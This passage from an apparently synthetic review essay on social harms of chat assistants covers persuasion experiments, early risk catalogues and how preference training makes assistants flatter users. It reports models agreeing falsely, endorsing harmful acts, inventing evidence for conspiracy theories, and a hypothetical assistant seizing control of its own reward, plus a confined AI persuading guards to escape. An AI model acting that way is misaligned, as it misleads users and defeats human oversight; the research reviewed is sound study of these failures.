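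At least one of her readers would have been further off. A reply beneath *Risks from AI persuasion* called even the moderate bots more extreme than anything likely within five years. It described a less dramatic danger for 2026, with "no exciting chatbots or AI personas", though chatbots did arrive. In that scenario, AI cut the cost of censorship to a hundredth and doubled the effect of propaganda.

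The 30% forecast for the assistant bot now looks low, although a single outcome can't show that it was, because things with a 30% chance happen fairly often. OpenAI's usage study showed that people do turn to assistants for advice, so part of the definition has clearly come true. The timing condition probably holds too, since ChatGPT was in mass use by mid-2025 and no publicly known AI could do most of a chief executive's job then or a year later. It is less certain whether people trust the answers more than a friend's or would find it hard to leave the assistant, because a count of questions doesn't measure either.

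The companion forecast is harder to score. In the pessimistic version, nearly all teenagers have tried a romantic chatbot by 2026 and 30% of young single people talk to one regularly. In the optimistic version, about 5% of the population use them and are embarrassed about it. ChatGPT's figures don't show which version is more accurate because they leave out companion apps. Barnes also treated the companion and the assistant as separate products, but many people now use the same chat window for both.

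She greatly underestimated how much data would be available. If a ten-minute conversation contains about ten messages, her 30 million paid conversations come to 300 million messages. ChatGPT handles 2.5 billion messages a day, so it reaches that total in about three hours. These messages differ somewhat from the data she had in mind, since users don't usually report afterwards what they have come to believe. But her premise about feedback was right, since developers did adopt preference training.

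Nothing that has happened since tests the tenfold ratio. It compares the chances of two kinds of catastrophe, and neither has occurred.

Even Barnes foresaw uniform opinion less clearly than dependence or flattery. She feared that people would split into isolated, increasingly rigid camps, with opinions converging within each camp while the camps drifted apart. In her optimistic future, AI systems help everyone keep a shared picture of reality based on sources like Wikipedia. She did worry that even careful attempts at truthfulness would lock in existing biases. But she mostly treated agreement as a protection, and did not consider that a billion people consulting the same few models might come to hold more similar opinions.

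In the table below, "stated" means a work describes the harm as a result of dealing with a machine of roughly human ability or less. "Partial" means it describes part of the mechanism, or a similar harm from a different kind of system. The marks are judgements. The row for Turchin and Denkenberger covers their scenarios for narrow AI.

| Work | Persuasion | Flattery | Emotional dependence | Uniform opinion |
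|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weizenbaum (1966) | partial | partial | partial | absent |
| Scheutz (2009) | stated | absent | stated | absent |
| Turkle (2011) | absent | partial | stated | absent |
| Armstrong on oracle AI | partial | absent | partial | absent |
| Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) | partial | absent | partial | absent |
| Sotala (2018 summary) | partial | absent | partial | absent |
| Russell (2019) | partial | absent | partial | absent |
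| Cotra (2021) | partial | partial | absent | absent |
| Weidinger and colleagues (2021) | stated | absent | partial | partial |
| Barnes (2021) | stated | stated | stated | partial |

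## Why did the catalogues leave out mass daily conversation?

The catalogues were meant to identify routes to disaster that others had overlooked, so a scenario in which a billion people talk to an assistant of ordinary ability would have belonged in them. Few of the writers explained why they left it out, since most had never thought of it. Any explanation has to be inferred from how they set their thresholds, sorted their scenarios and dated their forecasts, and from what they had read. Six explanations are worth testing, though some look weaker once checked against the texts.

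### Thresholds

The catalogues may have left out mass daily conversation because small harms were outside their scope. Bad advice about a rash falls far short of Sotala's threshold of ten million deaths, let alone the extinction or collapse that Turchin and Denkenberger required.

Turchin and Denkenberger made that choice openly when they set aside the "distortion of human values", unemployment and the deaths of alien civilisations. This directly supports the explanation in the case of their paper.

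But they didn't keep to the rule. "AI-driven unemployment" reappears in their main table as an example of what could go wrong with the narrow AI of their own day. They had thought of a way for it to grow, by driving people towards the superaddictive drug. So an excluded harm could come back once somebody saw how it might become large. They never tried this with everyday conversation. A threshold can't rule anything out until someone has estimated its size, and they made no estimate here, even a rough one. (Whether these harms would in fact pass the threshold is a separate question, for later.)

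A threshold of ten million deaths also sets no time limit. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes a more restrictive habit of portraying AI catastrophes as sudden, decisive events. Anyone who pictures catastrophe that way will dismiss a harm that does a little damage in each conversation, however large the total. Sotala partly relaxed this assumption. He argued that a catastrophe short of extinction could lead to a worse one by adding to "global turbulence", in which institutions come under strain and long-term planning gets harder, but he applied the idea only to disasters that had already killed millions.

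A severity threshold can't explain why Yampolskiy's paper left out mass daily conversation, because he didn't set one. He allowed for a range of dangerousness and counted unemployment as a mild case. He also mentioned IBM's Watson, a question-answering system that had picked up swearing from bad data. By that standard, a system that flatters its users would belong in the taxonomy too.

### The ladder of power

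Turchin and Denkenberger sorted scenarios by power and agency for practical reasons. The level of power roughly indicates how long people have to prepare, and the agent is the one to watch. This scheme might seem to have no place for a weak, harmless-looking product that a great many people use.

Turchin and Denkenberger's table had at least two columns where mass daily conversation could have gone. Besides the column for tools and oracles, there was one for humans who accept a small chance of disaster for personal gain, such as owners of large AI companies who put profit before safety. In that column, the entry for the narrow AI of the near future is "Early adoption of untested AI solutions". This is a reasonable description of what happened after November 2022, but the paper has no section on it. Sotala also counted weak systems. The abstract of his chapter places dangerous capabilities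 anywhere on the path from near-term "narrow AI" to superintelligence.

A weaker version of the claim does better. Something like flattery, uniformity and dependence can all be found in Turchin and Denkenberger's paper, but near the top of the ladder, among the failures of a benevolent AI that already runs the world:

- People tell the AI to increase happiness and to measure its success by counting smiles, so it covers the universe with printed smiles.
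- The AI improves people until they are happier, easier to control and "more similar", and they lose qualities such as love and creativity.
- The AI does so much good against people's will that they can no longer shape their own future and live like pets or children.

All of these would count as distortions of human values, yet the catalogue includes them. Once the writers had attached such harms to an all-powerful machine, they probably didn't think to look for them in a weak one. This is conjecture about their thinking, but anyone can check where they placed the scenarios.

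The scheme also had no measure of how many people use a system. Turchin and Denkenberger wrote that the danger from an AI-equipped virus depends on the number and power of the devices it infects, but they didn't apply the same reasoning to people in conversation. They also thought that most accidents have one main contributor and that prevention should concentrate on it, but a harm that builds up over a billion separate chats may not have a main contributor.

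### When machines would learn to talk

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that an AI able to understand language as well as an adult would probably also be able to do everything else people can do, or be very close to it. On that view, nobody needed to worry about a machine that could converse fluently but was otherwise unremarkable.

Turchin and Denkenberger, by contrast, expected narrow systems with "some natural language" perhaps as early as 2024, and gave human-level AI a 50% probability by 2061. Both dates come from a 2017 survey of AI researchers. They aren't quite comparable, since one is an early possibility and the other a midpoint, but language clearly comes first, possibly by decades. ChatGPT appeared a little over a year before 2024, so this was a good forecast of timing.

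The catalogues were less successful at predicting the form AI would take. They predicted self-driving cars, military drones and home robots, which presumably would need language mainly to follow instructions. They also discussed "prosaic AI", the researcher Paul Christiano's term for advanced AI built from existing techniques, mainly neural networks. Chat assistants fit that description well, but the dangers the catalogues listed for prosaic AI were a weapon, a "global brain" and a repressive state.

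Yampolskiy seems to have expected rather little of machines' language skills. He lists misheard commands among the hazards of a released AI, with the example of a system that hears "recognize speech" as "wreck a nice beach". He gives no dates, so we can't tell when he expected this to improve. The explanation therefore holds for Bostrom and may hold for Yampolskiy, but it doesn't hold for the longest of the catalogues.

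### Goals that somebody writes down

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023), a history of research on existential risk from AI, describes how researchers in the 2000s began to model an AI as a rational agent that maximises expected value. Such an agent picks whichever action scores best on average by some fixed measure. In the simplest version, a programmer writes the measure badly and disaster follows. Yampolskiy gives a clear example, in which somebody changes a plus to a minus and a system meant to cure cancer tries to cause as many cases as possible. He also expected companies to sell ready-made AI to which the buyer would "just add goals".

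Chat assistants get much of their manner from preference training, which can produce flattery without anyone writing an instruction to flatter. Christiano and colleagues published an influential version of the method in 2017, using simulated robots and video games. Writers who pictured goals as lines of code may not have been looking for faults that come from people's ratings.

Most of the omissions are excusable because Bostrom, Sotala and Yampolskiy, Yampolskiy writing alone, and Barrett and Baum had all finished by then. Turchin and Denkenberger had not, but they cite only Christiano's 2016 essay on prosaic AI. They did consider machines that work out what is good by observing human behaviour. Although they did not have the training method, their machine that counts smiles already shows the basic fault in sycophancy, which is rewarding a sign of approval instead of the real thing.

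Ignorance of preference training looks like a poor explanation for the omission, and the evidence for it is circumstantial. Burden and colleagues knew about the method. They illustrate misalignment with a text-based assistant that learns from feedback on whether its answers are helpful, and they point out that such a system could learn to make people think a bad answer is good. They then extend the example until the assistant takes control so that no human can interfere with its scores. This was reasonable because their subject was existential safety. But their example already included the relevant product and kind of training, and they treated the misled user as a stage on the way to a takeover.

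### A few guards and no public

Turchin and Denkenberger wrote that there seems to be "not much risk" from an AI before it leaves its initial confinement, except from bad advice sent through "thin information channels" such as a text interface. They mainly had in mind damage that would help the AI get out. Their one example of advice that harms people for another reason is Lem's toothpaste story. ChatGPT was little more than a text interface for its first users, so by this reasoning it belonged to the least worrying stage.

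Some writers did consider AI that was not confined. Half of Yampolskiy's grid deals with AI after release, and Sotala lists five reasons why owners might release an AI: profit or competition, crime or terrorism, ethical conviction, confidence that it is safe, and desperation, for instance when someone is close to death. The profit motive and confidence in safety explain much of why chat assistants reached the public.

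But the released machines don't interact with the general public either. Sotala's AI takes over a corporation and uses its resources. Yampolskiy does write about users, as people who give orders. One gives a command without thinking it through, and another has a mind-reading machine that tries to carry out a nightmare. In both cases the person influences the machine, and the harm comes from how it obeys.

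The image of the confined machine explains some of the omission, and the texts support this explanation better than most of the others. The rest seems to come from a wider habit of describing people as the machine's guards, masters or victims, and hardly ever as its regular companions.

### What they read

Turchin and Denkenberger cite more than a hundred works, including several novels, an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* and a ranking of popular TV shows. They cite nothing by Weizenbaum, Turkle, Scheutz or anyone else who wrote on the ethics of social robots. The closest work they cite is a book on Japan's hikikomori, which they use in discussing the idea of a superaddictive drug.

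Yampolskiy's 46 references don't include Weizenbaum or Turkle either, but he had read work closer to the subject. He cites Rosalind Picard's book *Affective Computing* and work on lying computers by Anton Nijholt and Cristiano Castelfranchi, whose paper appeared in a journal of computer ethics.

The reference lists show that two of the catalogues made no use of the best evidence then available on attachment to machines. Someone can read a book without citing it, though, and reading this one might not have changed their mind. Both lists also come from the same side, so they can't show whether the people who studied social robots read anything about superintelligence.

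Turchin and Denkenberger explain gaps like this by saying that some risks become "orphaned". These risks are in the literature, but current discussion ignores them, either because other risks are more fashionable or because they are "casualties of conflict between opposing groups of researchers". Emotional dependence in 2018 fits that description rather well.

There certainly was such a conflict. Seth Baum, who built the fault tree with Barrett, called the two sides "presentists", who wanted attention on existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who wanted it on AI that might transform the world. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, thought that the usual labels of "near-term" and "long-term" ran four questions together:

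- How advanced is the AI?
- How far in the future are its effects?
- How certain are they?
- How extreme are they?

If people treat an AI system's capability and the duration of its effects as one question, they overlook the lasting effects of present-day AI. Prunkl and Whittlestone warned that researchers might be neglecting this area, and said they concentrated their own work there largely for that reason. Mass conversation with an assistant of modest ability belongs in this area, but they didn't mention it. Their examples were inequality that current algorithms might make permanent, and changing norms about personal data.

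Their list of typical near-term issues covers privacy, biased algorithms, accidents with self-driving cars, and autonomous weapons, but it also leaves out flattery and companionship. Someone who had worked hard to reconcile the presentists with the futurists might still never have come across Turkle. There seems to have been a second divide, between both camps and work like hers, so the famous divide between presentists and futurists explains less about this omission than one would think.

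Attempts to measure the better-known divide, between AI safety and AI ethics, came later. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, but that 51% of authors with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both. The collaboration figure shows who writes with whom, not who reads whom. None of the twelve conferences specialises in social robots, and the study is at best indirect evidence about the catalogues of the 2010s.

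Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found little about social life, politics or the power of large technology companies. They are open critics of the field, and "little" is their own judgement. But Burden and colleagues, who are much more sympathetic to the field, also say that social and political scientists joined the discussion only as work on AI governance grew. Since critics and insiders agree on this gap, it is probably real. It is a plausible reason why the catalogues left out mass daily conversation, but that is still a guess.

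### Incompleteness and hindsight

These writers never claimed that their catalogues were complete. Sotala wrote that other crucial capabilities "no doubt exist" and included a "Something else" line in his summary table. Turchin and Denkenberger thought that most AI risks were beyond what anyone could then imagine.

This is honest and answers the charge of overconfidence, but it does little to answer the charge of neglect. A line for "Something else" doesn't help anyone who has to prepare. Turchin and Denkenberger also wanted "exhaustive taxonomies", because they thought one can't weigh hypotheses properly without a full range of them.

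The better defence is that the omission is easier to see in hindsight. To foresee the chat assistant in 2018, a writer had to guess that software would converse fluently while still mediocre at much else, that companies would offer it free to anybody with a phone, and that people would tell it their worries. Someone replying to Sotala's summary, on the question of remedies, warned how much depends on "the exact details of how these technologies turn out to work". Even experts writing much closer to the time could misjudge those details. In a chapter that came out in 2023, Burden and colleagues still described large language models and their relatives as "generally not that useful for assisting with practical tasks". Barnes did much better in 2021, but by then GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could already hold a conversation, and the catalogue writers had had nothing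 like it to try.

On the other hand, the catalogues did include very speculative scenarios. Turchin and Denkenberger listed a hostile message from aliens, an AI that stops working because it can't justify its own goals, and one that comes to believe in an afterlife and kills everybody to send them to paradise. A machine that tells people what they want to hear is a less wild idea than these, but it was much harder to pick out then, from everything else they might have added, than it is now.

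Hindsight seems a fair excuse for leaving out flattery and uniform opinion, since there was little to read about them before 2018. It is a weaker excuse for leaving out emotional dependence, because Weizenbaum's book was already about forty years old.

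## How persuasive are chat assistants, and does it match what was predicted?

A chat assistant told to argue for a political position can move the average person's stated opinion by roughly 10 points on a 100-point scale in about ten minutes. Most of the change has faded ten months later. Skilled human persuaders achieved less when they typed in the same kind of chat window. These experiments test deliberate persuasion, in which researchers tell the model what position to argue for. They don't cover assistants that shift opinions without being told to, by agreeing with users or suggesting words for them to write.

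### Opinions on policies and candidates

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which *Science* later published. The experiments involved 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Each participant rated a political statement, chatted with a model for two to ten turns, and rated the statement again. The models argued for assigned positions on 707 issues, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

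The average effect across all the versions tested was 9.4 points, and one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 11.8. Chatting with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Hause Lin and colleagues studied elections, using models that argued for particular candidates. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on this work and the previous study, describes one experiment on the 2024 American presidential race. The Berkman Klein Center's *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025) quotes the researchers' conclusion that such conversations can "meaningfully change voter attitudes and voting intentions" in three countries with different electoral systems. According to Nature Asia (2025), the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, but it could still change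 their views.

Neither study shows whether a person could have done better. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which compared models with people who had strong reasons to win. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also found talented amateurs through a tournament of 1,154 people and hired professional canvassers. Participants weren't told whether their partner was human.

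| Persuader | Shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best amateurs from the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 to 14 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. It didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

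In September 2026 the same researchers asked the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered about policy, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's remaining effect is small, but it is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers, because few people would remember which answer they were supposed to give.

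### Conspiracy theories, for and against

An earlier result had made persuasive AI look like good news. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to the evidence they gave with counterevidence. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. The 20% is relative to the starting level, so someone who began at 80 out of 100 would on average end at about 64. This is consistent with the psychologist Robbie Sutton's objection, reported in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, that most participants still believed the theory afterwards.

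Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* alerted *Science* readers in 2026 that Costello and colleagues had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had put stray rows into the public data. The researchers posted corrected data that September. Their main analyses now cover 2,044 believers and still show a fall in belief of about 20%. In *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The finding looks sound, though the journal was still evaluating the new analysis when it issued its notice.

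Several follow-up studies have tested when the method works. *Just the facts* tried eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people and found that the effect persisted under most of the changes. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) examined theories about events still in progress.

The most important follow-up tested whether the same technique could spread conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. GPT-4o with its usual safeguards raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 points when it argued against it. The two effects did not differ significantly in size,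 so the truth had no clear advantage in changing people's minds.

When a second conversation corrected the false claims made for a theory, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. Arguments against a theory also changed what people said they would post on social media far more than arguments for one did.

### Where the persuasion comes from

Before these experiments, many people expected personalisation to be the main danger. In *Artificial Influence* (2023), Burtell and Woodside wrote that persuasion works best when it is personal, and imagined a virtual romantic partner that steers its user against an election candidate. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues still wrote that most scholars agreed that messages tailored to the individual are powerful.

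The 2025 experiments compared personalisation with several other ways to make a model more persuasive:

| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A later version of GPT-4o of about the same size | 3.5 |
| Selecting the reply most likely to persuade, open models | 2.3 |
| The same selection, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
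| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 |

The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the system sent the one with the highest score. *Artificial Influence* had predicted this method, comparing it to a politician picking the best speech from a team of speechwriters. The method made a small open model, which anyone can download, about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Training models to imitate successful conversations made them hardly any more persuasive.

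Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, give some support to the weak result for personalisation. They found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one. They found the same for interactive messages, which conflicts with the gain from conversation in the much larger British experiments. But all of these experiments tested personalisation with little information about each person. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models a participant's opinion, the reasons for it and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and party. An assistant that has talked to someone every day for a year has far more information about them, and these experiments can't show how persuasive it could be with that information.

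The more persuasive versions made more checkable factual claims. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of additional persuasion. Instructing a model to supply evidence worked better than instructing it to tell stories or appeal to the participant's moral values.

The contest with human experts gives the best evidence for this explanation. A debater typically took 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The restriction also changed the length and timing of the messages, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of making fewer claims. But the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, for both human and AI persuaders.

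### What happens to accuracy

More claims also meant more false ones. In the 2025 experiments, 81% of the claims were accurate, but when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to focus on information, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that a system built for maximum persuasion would shift opinion by 15.9 points and make about 22 claims per conversation, nearly 30% of them inaccurate.

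The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. In one test, Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to fabricate information, and it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Participants also failed to notice the false claims. In the contest with experts, the share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that the partner had made things up. False claims therefore do the persuader very little harm, at least within a single conversation.

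This makes accuracy largely a decision for whoever builds or instructs the model. In the original debunking study, a fact-checker rated 99.2% of GPT-4 Turbo's claims as true, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. In the later study of conspiracy theories, telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its success in promoting them to 4.6 points, and it remained about as good at debunking. The remaining effect came partly from true facts selected to mislead.

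Costello and colleagues allowed four newer models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 promoted conspiracy theories and raised belief in them by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories even when told to support them, and belief fell by 14 points. Models still make some inaccurate political claims when told to be truthful. In a comment that Nature Asia quotes, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warned that models can spread "uneven inaccuracies" because of imbalances in the information they contain.

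### From opinions to actions

A change of opinion matters more if people act on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, which required a name and an email address. Compared with a neutral chat, a persuasive one raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

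The versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Of the eight strategies in the second experiment, giving information about the issue was among the best for changing opinions and the worst for getting people to sign. The effect on opinions was concentrated among people who didn't yet support the cause, and the effect on signing among those who already did. The finding about factual claims therefore explains how a model changes opinions, but an organiser who wants people to turn up may need a different approach.

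The results for donations were similar to those for petitions. In the last of the experiments with human experts, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased donations by 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity increased them by 7 pence. The canvassers were typing to strangers, which is not how they usually work. About four and a half months later, the researchers detected no difference between the two groups when participants made a new decision about donating.

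### Outside the laboratory

All these participants were paid to take part, which gave the model their attention, something campaigns find very hard to get. Those in the 2025 experiments had some choice about staying, since they could leave after two turns, and they stayed for seven on average. But Hackenburg and colleagues themselves doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political arguments with an AI.

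If a campaign got, say, 5% of voters to have one of these conversations, a shift of 12.9 points among them would move average opinion across the whole electorate by about 0.6 points. Ten months later, with 1.9 points of the shift left among those voters, the effect on the average would be about 0.1 points. A campaign that reached them in the last week of a close race could still benefit. The study of human experts cites reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations.

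Outside the experiments, opponents would also reply. Most of the experiments compare a persuasive chat with a neutral one, but a voter hears from several sides and may already have seen misleading advertisements that the AI would only replace. In the conspiracy experiments, a second, corrective conversation could undo the first, but it came immediately and the model admitted the deception. Distrust can also make people harder to persuade. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less successful at persuading people of economists' consensus views when those people saw it as politically biased.

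If both sides had equally good models, much of the effect might cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the models would then have the advantage, because they could decide which positions the models can be used to argue for.

### Compared with the catalogues

The catalogues were right that software might become more persuasive than people. In the expert study, none of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the AI's average. This fits Turchin and Denkenberger's idea of a system that beats people at a single task. It falls far short of Bostrom's superpower, which would have to exceed the rest of civilisation combined. The AI's advantage comes from typing speed and a huge supply of facts, with no sign of the special insight into human weakness that a master manipulator would need.

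Bostrom expected social skill to follow from general intelligence. Larger models are only slightly more persuasive. Their effect grows by 1.6 points with each tenfold increase in computing power, so doubling a 10-point effect through size alone would take about two million times as much. Better training could double it sooner. Still, the figures favour Ernest Davis's doubt that power keeps pace with intelligence.

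Most of these models followed researchers' instructions even when that meant promoting a conspiracy theory, and none had to have a goal of its own to do so. This is much closer to the use of AI by propagandists described in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* than to predictions of a machine scheming to escape.

The results are limited evidence about that escape. A confined AI would need to persuade one guard, and an average across thousands of strangers doesn't measure how far it could push a particular person it had studied. But the guard would be risking far more than a £1 bonus. More than half of those who initially opposed a policy still didn't support it after the AI had made its case, even though they risked nothing by changing their minds.

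Barnes's forecast is harder to check. She worried about an AI with the influence of a charismatic partner, built up over months of contact, but nearly all the evidence here comes from single conversations between strangers. The effect of one conversation mostly fades. Hackenburg and colleagues list whether the effects of hundreds of conversations would add up as a question for future research.

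## Why do chat assistants flatter their users, and what does it do to beliefs?

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the model what to argue, but a flattering assistant takes its position from the user and pushes them further in the direction they were already going. People tend to rate agreeable answers highly, so when companies train models on those ratings, the models agree more often. Researchers have measured fairly well how one flattering conversation affects a quarrel or a political opinion. The evidence is much weaker for the worst reported cases, in which users came to believe delusions.

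### How ratings become behaviour

A company starts with a base model, which has learned to continue text by processing an enormous amount of it. The company then trains the base model to imitate examples of good replies, a step that engineers call supervised fine-tuning. Preference training usually comes next, and works like this:

1. A model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and raters pick the one they prefer. Some of the raters may be other models.
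2. The company trains a second model, the preference model, to predict those choices. It gives every answer a score, or reward.
3. The assistant writes many more answers, the preference model scores them, and the training adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The second step commonly uses the Bradley–Terry formula, a standard way to turn paired comparisons into scores. If answers A and B have the scores r_A and r_B, then

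P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, an answer that scores 1 point higher wins about 73% of the time, and one that scores 3 points higher wins about 95%. Training the preference model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

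Suppose raters care only about accuracy and agreement, so that reward = a × accuracy + b × agreement. A tenant is sure that his landlord has broken the law, and asks whether she has. She hasn't. The assistant could tell him that, which scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for agreement, or tell him he has a strong case, which scores 0 and 1. If a = 1 and b = 0.6, the rewards are 1 and 0.6, and raters prefer the true answer about 60% of the time, because σ(0.4) is about 0.60. But most raters don't know tenancy law. If they can't check the facts, accuracy influences their choices less, and a might fall to 0.2. The rewards are then 0.2 and 0.6, and raters prefer the flattering answer about 60% of the time.

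The third step can turn a mild 60–40 bias into a much stronger one, because training steers the assistant toward the highest-scoring answer, and in the second case that is always the flattering one. If the company trained hard enough for that score, raters who preferred flattery six times in ten would produce an assistant that flattered this tenant nearly every time. Companies usually stop short of that and mix in other rewards. An answer that is both true and welcome scores highest of all, so the formula can favor a false answer only when the truth is unwelcome.

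### Do raters really reward agreement?

Cotra had suggested in 2021 that training on approval might produce sycophants, and Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, gave the early demonstration. They ran four tests on five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta:

- They asked for comments on poems, arguments and mathematical solutions. The comments were more positive when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and more negative when the user disliked it.
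- They challenged answers by saying "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.
- They suggested a wrong answer while admitting that they were unsure of it. This cut accuracy by up to 27%, with Meta's Llama 2 suffering most.
- They attributed famous poems to the wrong poets. The assistants often went along with the error, although they could name the right poet when asked directly.

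These tests show that the assistants were sycophantic, but not why. So Sharma, Tong and colleagues also looked at 15,000 pairs of answers that human raters had compared for Anthropic. They used GPT-4 to describe each pair by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. They then fitted a logistic formula like the one above to see which features predicted the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors that raters would prefer an answer, though they also tended to prefer truthful answers.

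No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. In the terms of the invented example, b is at most about 0.24, well below 0.6. The raters' bias therefore seems real but small, and its effect depends heavily on the later training. When Sharma, Tong and colleagues selected answers more and more strongly with the preference model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

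*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 saved versions of open models from five families, from the base model through to release. The base models hardly ever dropped a stated answer because the user objected, but every version with later training did. When the objection named a different answer, most of these later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

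This is good evidence that the later training, which includes supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training, causes the models to cave in. If the habit is already there after fine-tuning, as the result seems to imply, raters' choices can't be the whole cause. The models may also learn it from example replies that apologise too readily. Yao and colleagues found a second kind of sycophancy with a different origin, and they note that earlier researchers had detected sycophancy even in base models. Base models learn from text in which people flatter one another.

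### The update of April 2025

The best-known failure came from an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version praised people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had made several changes at once, including an extra reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. That reward was very close to the "naive customer feedback" that Barnes had warned about four years earlier. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had each looked useful alone but had together weakened the main reward that was keeping sycophancy in check. In the invented example, this would be like raising b while a stays the same. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post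 that reproduces part of the company's first statement, adds that OpenAI had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI's testing failed to stop the update. The standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests that could stop a release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update based on the good results. Those results came partly from the same kind of approval that had caused the problem, so a more flattering model would tend to do well on them.

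OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and on Monday began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to treat behavioural faults as grounds for blocking them. All this is OpenAI's own account, given without published measurements, and the company was tentative about the cause. But it had little to gain from admitting that it had overruled its testers.

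### Advice about quarrels

An assistant does little damage by agreeing with a user who credits a poem to the wrong poet. But people increasingly ask assistants about their own lives, where flattery is harder to spot because there is often no fact to check. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did.

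That average covers very different material. One set contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided against the poster every time, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. Another set contained 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The models endorsed 47% of the statements on which they took a clear side.

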